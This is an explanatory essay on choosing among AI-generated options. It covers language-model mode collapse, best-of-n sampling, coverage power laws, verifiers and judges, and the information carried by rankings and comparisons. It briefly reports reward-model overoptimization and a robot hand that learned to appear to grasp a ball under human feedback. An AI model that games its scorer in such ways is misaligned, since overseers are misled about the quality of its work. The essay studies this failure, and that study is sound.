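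At r = 0.75 that factor is one half, so the best of eight timetables is 0.71 standard deviations better than average instead of 1.42. That gain falls between the 0.56 from the best of two independent timetables and the 0.85 from the best of three. If the standard deviation is an hour of driving, the manager saves 43 minutes instead of 85. To save 85 minutes, the manager would have to choose from roughly 270 timetables with the same correlation.

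| Correlation between options (r) | Gain from the best of eight (standard deviations) | Independent options with the same gain |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 1.23 | between 5 and 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | between 3 and 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | between 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | fewer than 2 |

This discount is separate from the Vendi score, which depends on what the options contain. A north-depot plan and a south-depot plan may have nothing in common and still take almost the same time.

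### How repetitive language models are

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give nearly the same few answers to a request that allows many. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues gave 20 language models 1,100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle or a car recommendation, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs of answers to decide which answers were really different. On 100 further pairs, it agreed with human labels 79 percent of the time according to the main text, or 71 percent according to the appendix, so the counts of different answers are approximate.

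Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 2.88. These are counts of kinds, and the effective number can be lower. For example, if ten answers fall into three kinds that appear eight times, once and once, the effective number is only 1.9. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. Eight of the paper's authors answered the same question and named eight different cars.

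Within a model family, the larger models often gave fewer distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, was the most varied, with 6.74 distinct answers, but its answers were often poor. On a ten-point scale that credits only new answers and weights them by quality, it scored 2.81 and GPT-4o scored 3.27.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model they tested to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto word for word. A set of options from several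 models may therefore be less varied than it looks.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt typically have an embedding similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. The answers still share a topic, a length and a tone. The Vendi score is therefore a poor guide to the number of ideas if it uses these embeddings unadjusted. Eight answers with a similarity of 0.7 between every pair have a score of only 3.0, although each could contain its own idea. At a similarity of 0.8 the score is about 2.2, but this doesn't show that the user has only about two real choices.

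Some repetition remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. We don't know how this compares with people, because neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to get one, but suspected that most of the answers were AI-generated.

They also counted ideas directly by asking 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and having a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but that includes 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85 percent used a river and the effective number was 1.86. That is close to the seven-and-one menu, except that the minority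 contained several kinds. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so answers on other subjects should vary somewhat more.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 current open-weight models. Many of the poems on common topics and in common forms were repetitive, but large samples included novel ones, and for especially unusual prompts the variety approached that of human poets. A person reading eight poems on a common subject would probably not see a novel one.

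### How far asking for variety helps

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the problem to the people whose ratings developers use to train models. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal scores for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. They theorize that training on such ratings raises the original probability of each equally good answer to some power above 1, then rescales the results. If a model originally produces one kind of joke 75 percent of the time and an equally good kind 25 percent of the time, squaring and rescaling these shares gives 90 and 10 percent, and the effective number of kinds falls from 1.75 to 1.38.

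Their remedy is to ask for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as a direct request on a measure of diversity. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. But most of the gain seems to come from asking for a list. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the method does about as well as a plain request for a list of answers, or worse. When GPT-4o was asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities in the user's prompt lowered coverage from 92.8 to 87.2 percent.

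Asking for one answer at a time can also produce varied options if the model's earlier answers stay in its context. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues kept asking for a different answer in the same conversation, and three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. Rephrasing the prompt or telling the model to be original helped only a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a similar result with newer models. Asking each model to act as a poet known for startling imagery produced a 66 percent increase in the number of directions in which its embeddings varied. But the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled from 20 percent, so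 some answers may seem varied only because they are obscure. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were any good.

Changing how the program samples words has been less successful. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a rule designed to increase variety, and 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Developers can also alter the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring selected layers of a model gave more variety with high accuracy. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights for a word-association test. Each model's ten most common words had made up a quarter of its output, and the adjustment reduced that share by about 10 percentage points.

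The effect on quality depends on the method. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had another language model grade the writing, and found that both plain lists and the standard version of their method lowered quality, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasoned first or continued over several turns, improved quality in larger models. For factual questions with many correct answers, nearly all the answers stayed correct. They also noticed that quality falls when too many answers are requested at once.

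Asking for more varied options can be worthwhile even if it lowers their average quality. If it reduces the correlation between eight options from 0.75 to 0.25, the gain from picking the best rises from 0.71 to 1.23 standard deviations. The user benefits as long as the average option gets worse by less than 0.52 standard deviations and the spread stays the same. A user who takes the first option without reading the rest gets only the loss in quality.

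Asking for variety also changes the proposal distribution, and so changes how many bits the selection supplies. Suppose the manager asks for timetables using both depots, and half of them then use the south one. Always picking a south-depot timetable is now a 1-bit departure from the proposals instead of 3. The result is still 3 bits from the system's original proposals, but the request supplied 2 of them.

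## Measured returns to best-of-n sampling

A varied set of options helps only if at least one is good and the chooser can find it. Researchers who study best-of-n sampling measure the two separately. Coverage is the chance that at least one of n samples is good. The quality of the selected sample also depends on the scorer. Suppose a planning program generates 64 timetables for each working day, and at least one is good on 90 percent of days. Coverage is then 90 percent, even if the program's scorer picks a good timetable on only 50 percent of days.

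Coverage never falls as n grows, because extra samples can't remove a good option that is already there, but the quality of the selected sample can fall. A natural scale for both is log2 n, because each doubling of n raises the cap on selection by exactly 1 bit. The gain per doubling is therefore also the gain per bit of the cap.

### Recent results

The smallest sets of options in these studies are about as large as those a person chooses from. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the right point on a screen, such as a button that an instruction describes. The share of cases in which at least one of eight samples was correct was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's single default answer. Having a program pick the sampled point closest to the others changed accuracy by between -1.4 and +0.3 points. This rule tended to miss correct points because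 they were often rare among the eight. Choosing could make a difference in only 23.1 percent of cases, because in the rest the samples were all correct or all wrong.

A better generator doesn't necessarily help either. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) drew 16 samples per problem and used a trained verifier to help select an answer. Switching to a larger generator, Qwen2.5-14B, with the same verifier raised coverage by 2.80 points but raised the accuracy of the selected answers by only 0.58 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

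A better scorer can make a large difference. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) drew 32 samples for each of a set of Countdown arithmetic puzzles. On the 3,483 puzzles with both right and wrong samples, the most common answer was wrong 24.7 percent of the time. A trained verifier reduced this to 3.1 percent.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared four reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer, at a much larger n. They took the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions (MMLU) and competition problems (MATH). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the model's ordinary answers.

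| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | -5.6 | -5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Since 8,192 is 2^13, every result in the table used 13 doublings and has the same cap of 13 bits, whether or not the scorer puts correct answers first. The best result averages a 3.2 percent gain per doubling. The weakest scorer made the answers to school mathematics problems worse, and its loss on MMLU is about as large as the margin of error.

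### Gains per doubling

Much of this research builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 128 MATH problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples per problem to 98.44 percent with 10,000. They also tested three ways of selecting an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same increase in samples, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

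*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed an existing set of 256 attempts by an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time, and at least one of the 256 was right for 88 percent of problems. The most common answer was right for 45 percent of problems. Its accuracy was already about that high with 64 attempts, so nearly all of the gain came in the first six doublings of the number of attempts, at about 3 points each.

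The next table converts these results to percentage points per doubling. It also includes SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, on which Brown and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts each.

| Study and task | Samples | Doublings | Coverage gain per doubling | Gain in selected answer per doubling |
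|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *ScaleDiag*, points on a screen | 1 to 8 | 3 | 1.7 to 3.7 | -0.5 to 0.1 |
| Bay and Yearick, MATH | 1 to 256 | 8 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | 100 to 10,000 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Brown and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 1 to 250 | 8 | 5.0 | 5.0, if tests do the selecting |

The software result is the exception because a program can run tests on each attempt. However, the same tests both select the answer and grade it, which makes the method look better than it is. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3 percent of the faults, the tests could give different results when run twice on the same solution, although leaving out those faults made little difference.

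Repeated sampling can also save money when tests are available. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

Most of these measurements use small models, several of them from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The gap between coverage and selection is probably more general, because it appears across several tasks and selection methods.

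### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks, coverage after n samples was close to

$$\text{coverage}\approx e^{-an^{-b}},$$

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, this is approximately 1 - an^(-b), so the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of n. Each doubling then multiplies that share by 2^(-b). If b is 1, a doubling halves it. If b is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many samples.

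This is surprising, because repeated attempts at a single problem should do much better. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. For a problem the model solves one time in ten, the chance that every attempt fails is 35 percent after 10 attempts, 12 percent after 20 and 1.5 percent after 40.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how the failure rate can fall exponentially on each problem but follow a power law across a whole set. They confirmed the exponential fall on individual MATH problems, using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia family of open models. The power law appears only when we average over problems of different difficulty. The model soon solves the easy problems, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder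 ones.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average chance that n attempts all fail is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The average failure rate therefore falls from one half with one attempt to one eighth with seven and one sixteenth with fifteen, even though the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b-1), and that the converse holds under mild extra assumptions. A smaller b means more very hard problems and slower improvement. If no problem is very hard, the average failure rate falls faster than any power law.

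This explanation also gives a way to forecast coverage with less compute. A researcher can estimate how success rates vary across problems and calculate the curve from that, instead of extending a measured curve. In simulated data, this reduced the error in b by about a factor of ten.

### Problems that samples and judges share

Differences in difficulty between problems also explain why ten samples may help much less than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96 percent coverage. The actual coverage is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

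The attempts therefore look strongly correlated when we pool all the problems. Bay and Yearick measured a correlation of 0.40 between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem, but almost all of that came from differences in difficulty between problems. The remaining correlation between separate runs on a fixed problem was about 0.0007. A user with one request can't average over problems, so sampling again helps a lot if the model sometimes gets that request right and hardly at all if the request is one of the 44.

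Using another model may not solve this. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on each problem have a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly fail on the same problems. Some problems are too hard for repeated sampling to solve. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, all eight Pythia models failed every problem in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

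Judges share mistakes too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority vote among more judges can even make the accepted answers less reliable. This happens when wrong acceptances increase by a larger factor than right ones. Iyengar found this on those MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

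### Why selection stops improving

The most common answer among the samples may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, a particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. With eight samples, the right answer appears at least once 94 percent of the time. But as the number of samples grows, that wrong answer becomes almost certain to be the most common, so the accuracy of choosing the most common answer falls from 30 percent towards zero.

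If the wrong answers were all scattered, the same 30 percent would win the vote. In the results that Bay and Yearick analysed, the right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20 percent of problems, but voting got 45 percent of problems right. In more than half of the problems that voting got right, the right answer was the most common one but still a minority of the samples.

A checker that accepts or rejects each option has a different limit. Suppose one proposed timetable in ten is good, and that the checker accepts 90 percent of good timetables and 10 percent of bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. If the program picks at random from the accepted timetables, it can't do better than 50 percent. Iyengar gives the chance of ending with a good one as

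$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right),$$

where a is the share of proposals that are both good and accepted, here 0.09, and s is the share accepted, here 0.18. With eight proposals the formula gives 40 percent, compared with coverage of 57 percent. With 64 it gives 50 percent, although coverage is 99.9 percent. Reducing wrong acceptances from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the limit to 91 percent, which no number of extra samples could do.

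### How more samples can make the result worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection by a flawed scorer can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, selected answers with the smaller models, and graded those answers with the large one.

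The grades rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the average improvement was close to

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, which they calculated from the usual formula, ln n - (n-1)/n. The constant α describes the early gain and β how quickly the scorer's errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the improvement is α²/(4β). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

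The number of samples at which improvement peaks depends on the scorer. If the peak were at 1,000 samples, going from one sample to two would provide 33 percent of the maximum improvement, the best of eight would provide 70 percent, and the best of 100 would provide 95 percent. At 60,000 samples, the improvement would have fallen to 91 percent of the maximum. A person choosing from eight options would be on the steep early part of this curve, where each doubling still helps.

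One of their examples shows a mistake by the scorer. They asked a language model, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored a sponge highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, though the large reward model graded that answer much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the large model graded higher than the sponge. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the curve is smooth only in the average.

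Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that the scorer becomes less reliable as selection moves towards outputs unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the scorer may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. Ordinary random errors can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves, selecting harder would always improve true quality, though by less than the score rose.

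A simple model can reproduce a reversal. Suppose one in 100 proposed timetables is good, and one in 10,000 scores even higher but is unusable, perhaps because it relies on a closed bridge. All others score lower than both kinds. The program picks a good timetable if its n proposals include at least one good timetable and none of the higher-scoring unusable ones.

| Proposals (n) | Cap in bits (log2 n) | At least one is good | The chosen one is good |
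|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| 460 | 8.8 | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 100.0% | 36.8% |

The program does best with about 460 proposals. Beyond that, it has almost certainly found a good timetable already, and further proposals mostly increase the chance of finding a misleading one.

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off by putting an upper limit on how far best-of-n sampling can fall short of a good alternative. One part of the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows with the square root of n. Choosing among n samples can make any output at most n times as likely, which is also the reason for the cap on selection. This includes outputs the scorer misjudges, so the average squared error can be up to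 n times as large among selected outputs as among ordinary ones, and the typical error up to √n times as large. That √n factor is 2.8 for eight samples and about 90 for 8,192.

This is a worst case, and the gain of 41.7 percent on MATH shows that a scorer can remain useful at 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues also tested an alternative that favors high-scoring answers without always choosing the highest. With the weakest scorer on school mathematics problems, it turned the loss of 5.6 percent into a gain of 0.9 percent. In many other cases, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

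Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they used reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to get higher scores. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did, measured by KL divergence, for the same improvement. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. The same number of bits can therefore produce very different improvements, even with the same scorer.

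### When a person makes the choice

Coverage doesn't depend on who chooses, so the coverage results also apply to a person choosing from the same number of options. But a person reads perhaps eight options, so only the first three doublings apply. The selection results carry over less well, because most of these tasks have one correct answer that the scorer has to recognize, whereas a manager choosing a timetable may care about something only the manager can judge.

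A person choosing from eight unfiltered proposals is also fairly unlikely to get a worse result by searching too far. In the closed-bridge example, only about one menu in 1,250 would contain an unusable timetable with a misleadingly high score. If the program instead generated 10,000 proposals and showed the manager the eight with the highest scores, most menus would contain at least one such timetable.

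However, the manager may be able to correct the scorer's mistake. Those 10,000 proposals would contain only one misleading timetable on average, so almost every menu of eight would also include good ones. Always taking the highest-scoring proposal would give a good result 37 percent of the time. A manager who knows about the bridge could raise that to nearly 100 percent, which is a factor of 2.7, or 1.4 bits. With a million proposals, about 100 would be misleading. They would fill all eight places on the menu, so the manager's choice could not improve the result.

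*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) presents a mathematical model of someone looking for a compatible person. They can either meet two candidates or let an AI system search 10,000 using imperfect representations of them. The AI search finds a better match on average when compatibility depends on ten or fewer characteristics, but meeting two people works better when it depends on 150 or more. By the log2 cap, meeting two people supplies at most 1 bit of accurate selection, while the AI search supplies at most 13.3 bits of error-prone selection. The model assumes that people judge accurately once they meet, which is optimistic.

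People can also choose an option that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball. Their experiment treated the large reward model's grades as the truth, so their curve leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want.

How the options are presented may also matter. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) examines how people choose when an image generator shows several designs at once. According to the paper, researchers have paid more attention to how AI outputs shape people's ideas than to how displaying several outputs affects which one people choose. If people are drawn to the middle of a set, they will tend to miss an unusual option even when it is the best one.

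*Give Me a Choice* (2024) reports an experiment that offered participants one, two, four or six actions, which an AI system had selected in advance. Participants offered only one felt less autonomous than the others, and their task was less demanding than it was for those offered four or six. Accuracy appeared to fall as the number of actions rose, but the differences between two, four and six weren't statistically significant. The experiment gives no sign that people's accuracy rises with each doubling of the number of actions, as coverage does. Accuracy alone can't explain why, because a longer list may be more likely to contain the right action but also make that action harder to pick out.

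## What rankings, ratings and pairwise comparisons add

So far the manager has only picked one of the eight timetables. They could also rank all eight, rate each one or compare them two at a time. Any of these could give the AI system more information about the manager's preferences, but whether that leads to a better timetable depends mainly on whether the system can search again.

### The ceiling for each format

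An answer can carry at most log2 of the number of possible answers.

| Feedback on eight timetables | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| One pick | 8 | 3 |
| A knockout of seven comparisons | 128 | 7 |
| Thumbs up or down for each | 256 | 8 |
| A full ranking | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| A five-point rating of each | 390,625 | 18.6 |

A ranking of 8 options has 8 candidates for first place, 7 for second and so on, which gives 8 factorial, or 40,320, possible orders. Choosing first place supplies the same 3 bits as a single pick, and ordering the rest supplies up to 12.3 more.

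In a knockout, the manager compares the timetables in four pairs, then compares the winners until one is left. The overall winner takes part in three of the seven comparisons, and those three results are the 3 bits that identify it. The other four comparisons are between timetables the manager won't use.

Rating eight timetables on a five-point scale can convey more information than fully ranking them, even though some ratings must tie. Ratings can show whether any of the timetables is good, while a ranking looks the same whether all eight are terrible or excellent. Pairwise comparisons have the same limitation because, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out, they contain only relative information.

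### Why answers usually carry less

An answer carries the maximum number of bits only if every possible answer is equally likely. Suppose the manager reads down the list and compares each timetable with the best so far. This takes seven comparisons, like the knockout, but the results become easier to predict. If the list is in random order, the eighth timetable beats the best of the other seven only one time in eight, so the last comparison carries 0.54 bits on average. Together, the seven comparisons carry 5.2 bits, compared with 7 for the knockout, although both methods find the same winner.

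Answers can also depend on one another. The manager could compare all 28 pairs of timetables, but if the answers are consistent, together they give a ranking, which can't carry more than 15.3 bits. Sixteen well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the whole order.

An example from *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* shows why the choice of pairs matters. Someone prefers A to B, C to D, and then B to C, which settles the order of all four. The third answer was lucky, because six orders were still possible after the first two, and B ranks above C in only one of them. Comparing B with C therefore gives 0.65 bits on average, while comparing A with C would give 1 bit. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) likewise finds that choosing pairs carefully gives more information per answer when people can make only a few comparisons.

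Ratings carry fewer bits than the maximum when they cluster on a few scores. If half of the manager's ratings are fours, a quarter are threes and a quarter are fives, each rating carries at most 1.5 bits, and all eight together carry at most 12.

### Two models of how people choose

People also answer inconsistently. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each option a score, s, and making the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference:

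$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If the scores are equal, the manager chooses A half the time. The manager chooses A 73 percent of the time if its score is higher by 1, and 95 percent of the time if it is higher by 3.

Suppose a colleague knows that two timetables' scores differ by 1 but has no idea which is higher. The manager's answer is right only 73 percent of the time, so it gives the colleague 0.16 bits about which timetable the manager really values more. If the scores differed by 3, the answer would give 0.72 bits. An answer the colleague could already predict with 95 percent confidence gives at most 0.29 bits, however reliable the manager is.

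*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose questions for people teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. The method estimates how uncertain the answer is, then subtracts the uncertainty that comes from human inconsistency. This rules out questions with obvious answers and questions about neutral words such as "table", which people label almost at random.

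They model rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. The manager picks a favourite from all eight timetables, then another from the remaining seven, and so on. At each step, a timetable's chance of being the pick is proportional to e^s. If r_1 is the timetable in first place, r_2 the one in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(r_1,\ldots,r_8)=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\frac{e^{s_{r_j}}}{\sum_{i=j}^{8}e^{s_{r_i}}}.$$

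If all the scores are equal, every order has a probability of 1 in 40,320. The ranking then has the maximum entropy, 15.3 bits, but all of it comes from chance, as with the eight-sided die.

The colleague's uncertainty also limits how much information a ranking can provide. If the manager ranks timetables by one of four possible concerns, such as driving time or fairness, even a perfectly consistent ranking gives at most 2 bits about which concern it is, and a single pick might already give both bits.

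### Information elicited and information used

Suppose the firm has to use one of the eight timetables tomorrow. If the manager ranks all eight, the firm uses the one in first place, and the other 12.3 bits of the ranking don't affect the deliveries. The cap of 3 bits still applies because the result is one of the eight.

A different format can help the manager choose more accurately. For example, a manager who finds the best timetable half the time might always find it by comparing timetables in pairs. The average gain would then rise from 1.24 bits to 2.48, but the cap still applies because the improvement comes from picking a better timetable. The rest of the ranking becomes useful if the firm can't use its favourite, perhaps because a van breaks down, and needs its second choice.

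*The Human at the Console* draws a similar lesson from the decision theorist Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, namely that checking is worthwhile only when it can change an action. Developers of language models sometimes collect information and then discard it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes early projects in which people compared two answers on an eight-point scale, which can convey at most 3 bits, and developers then reduced each response to a binary signal to train the reward model.

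The rest of the ranking can improve the result if the system searches again, and the proof of the cap then also covers the ranking. There are 40,320 possible rankings, and the second search would produce a timetable in response to each. By giving one ranking, the manager selects one of these timetables, so they can make any kind of timetable at most 40,320 times as likely as a random ranking would. This raises the cap to 15.3 bits, but the manager never sees these timetables and has to rely on the system to work out from the ranking what to look for.

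Suppose the system uses the ranking to estimate what the manager values, draws 1,000 new proposals and selects the one with the highest estimate. If quality follows a bell curve and the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the manager's valuations, the selected proposal averages 1.62 standard deviations above a typical one, compared with 1.42 for the best of the original eight. If the correlation is 0.3, the average falls to 0.97, and the firm would do better to use the manager's first pick.

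### Seven bits or 33

In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, debate how far a search can get with human feedback. They discuss AI systems that propose plans for very hard tasks. The worry is that good plans are extremely rare among those such a system could propose.

Steinhardt doubted that it matters much whether one plan in a hundred is good or one in ten billion. He called the gap between 7 bits and 33 "not a clear qualitative difference". Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train a neural network to imitate those judgements, then use reinforcement learning to search for plans that the network rates as good.

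Habryka asked how this could work if judging a single plan takes ten hours of thought, since finding one good plan among 100 million would then take about 100,000 years. Steinhardt replied that this assumes all the bad plans look equally bad, whereas people can compare them and the system can move towards the better ones. His example was an earlier experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Hardly any early attempts would have succeeded, but people could say which of two attempts was more like a backflip.

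Habryka agreed that comparisons help, but guessed that they still wouldn't supply 33 bits in a reasonable time if each evaluation took ten hours. He was more hopeful about detailed feedback on how a plan works. Steinhardt had similarly suggested having people mark the part of a plan they object to.

Habryka's calculation is right for yes-or-no verdicts on random plans, but too optimistic when only one plan in ten billion is good. At ten hours per verdict, finding that plan would take about 11 million years. If the person could instead answer questions that each ruled out half of the remaining plans, 33 questions at ten hours each would take 330 hours. Verdicts are slower because almost all of them are "no". A verdict carries 0.08 bits on average when one plan in a hundred is good, but about 3.5 billionths of a bit when one in ten billion is.

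Steinhardt's argument therefore shows that rarity alone doesn't put good plans out of reach, but not that useful questions exist for every problem. With a combination lock, nobody can tell which of two wrong combinations is closer to opening it. Habryka's example was reversing a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the right input is very hard to find, even though a guess is easy to check. Comparisons help only if some bad plans are closer to good ones than others and people can recognize which. That seems likely for timetables but is much less clear for curing cancer.

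Another participant pointed out that judges make mistakes. If a judge approves one in every million harmful plans, and only one plan in ten billion is good, about 10,000 harmful plans will pass for every good one. Steinhardt answered that people can double-check. Two such checks, if independent, would let through one harmful plan for every hundred good ones. The other participant replied that the checks wouldn't be independent. This is a serious objection, since Iyengar found that language models acting as judges often accept the same wrong answers.

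Steinhardt also said that 33 bits was far too optimistic. He gave even odds that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000, though he expected the obstacle to be cost and engineering rather than anything more fundamental. At one bit per ten-hour evaluation, supplying that many bits would take one person between 5 and 500 years of full-time work. Habryka's concern about slow evaluations is therefore stronger at Steinhardt's estimate than at 33 bits, even if every question is a good one.

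### Information per minute

Formats with higher ceilings can take longer to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured how long people took to answer questions about words. They then used records of human ratings to simulate answers and counted how many a program needed to classify words with 75 percent accuracy. The table shows their results for lists of four words, along with the ceilings and total times that follow from them.

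| Question | Ceiling (bits) | Seconds per answer | Ceiling per minute (bits) | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label one word | 1.0 | 4.4 | 14 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 3.0 | 6.5 | 28 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 24 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking requires 85 percent fewer answers than labelling, but only 42 percent less total time. Picking takes slightly less total time than ranking, even though it requires more than twice as many answers. After 1,000 questions, the program's error was only about 20 percent lower when people picked from ten words than when they picked from two.

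Studies disagree about whether ratings or comparisons are quicker. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people judged the behaviour of simulated robots, giving about 14 ratings or 8.7 pairwise preferences per minute. Comparisons were especially slow when two videos looked very similar. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found comparisons quicker for paintings, at 10.7 seconds each versus 27.3 seconds per rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in speed among eight participants, who read about twice as much text for a comparison as for a rating.

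People compared paintings more quickly than they rated them, but most of that advantage disappears when speed is measured in bits. At the measured speeds, comparisons could provide at most 5.6 bits per minute, and ratings on a five-point scale would provide at most 5.1. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that ratings can produce a rough order fairly efficiently, but that comparisons are much more efficient for a precise one, because each additional person's ratings add less information.

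People can provide some extra information without spending any more time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses how long people take to answer to estimate how strong their preferences are. This predicted preferences better than using the choices alone, though the researchers have not yet tested it in large-scale training of language models.

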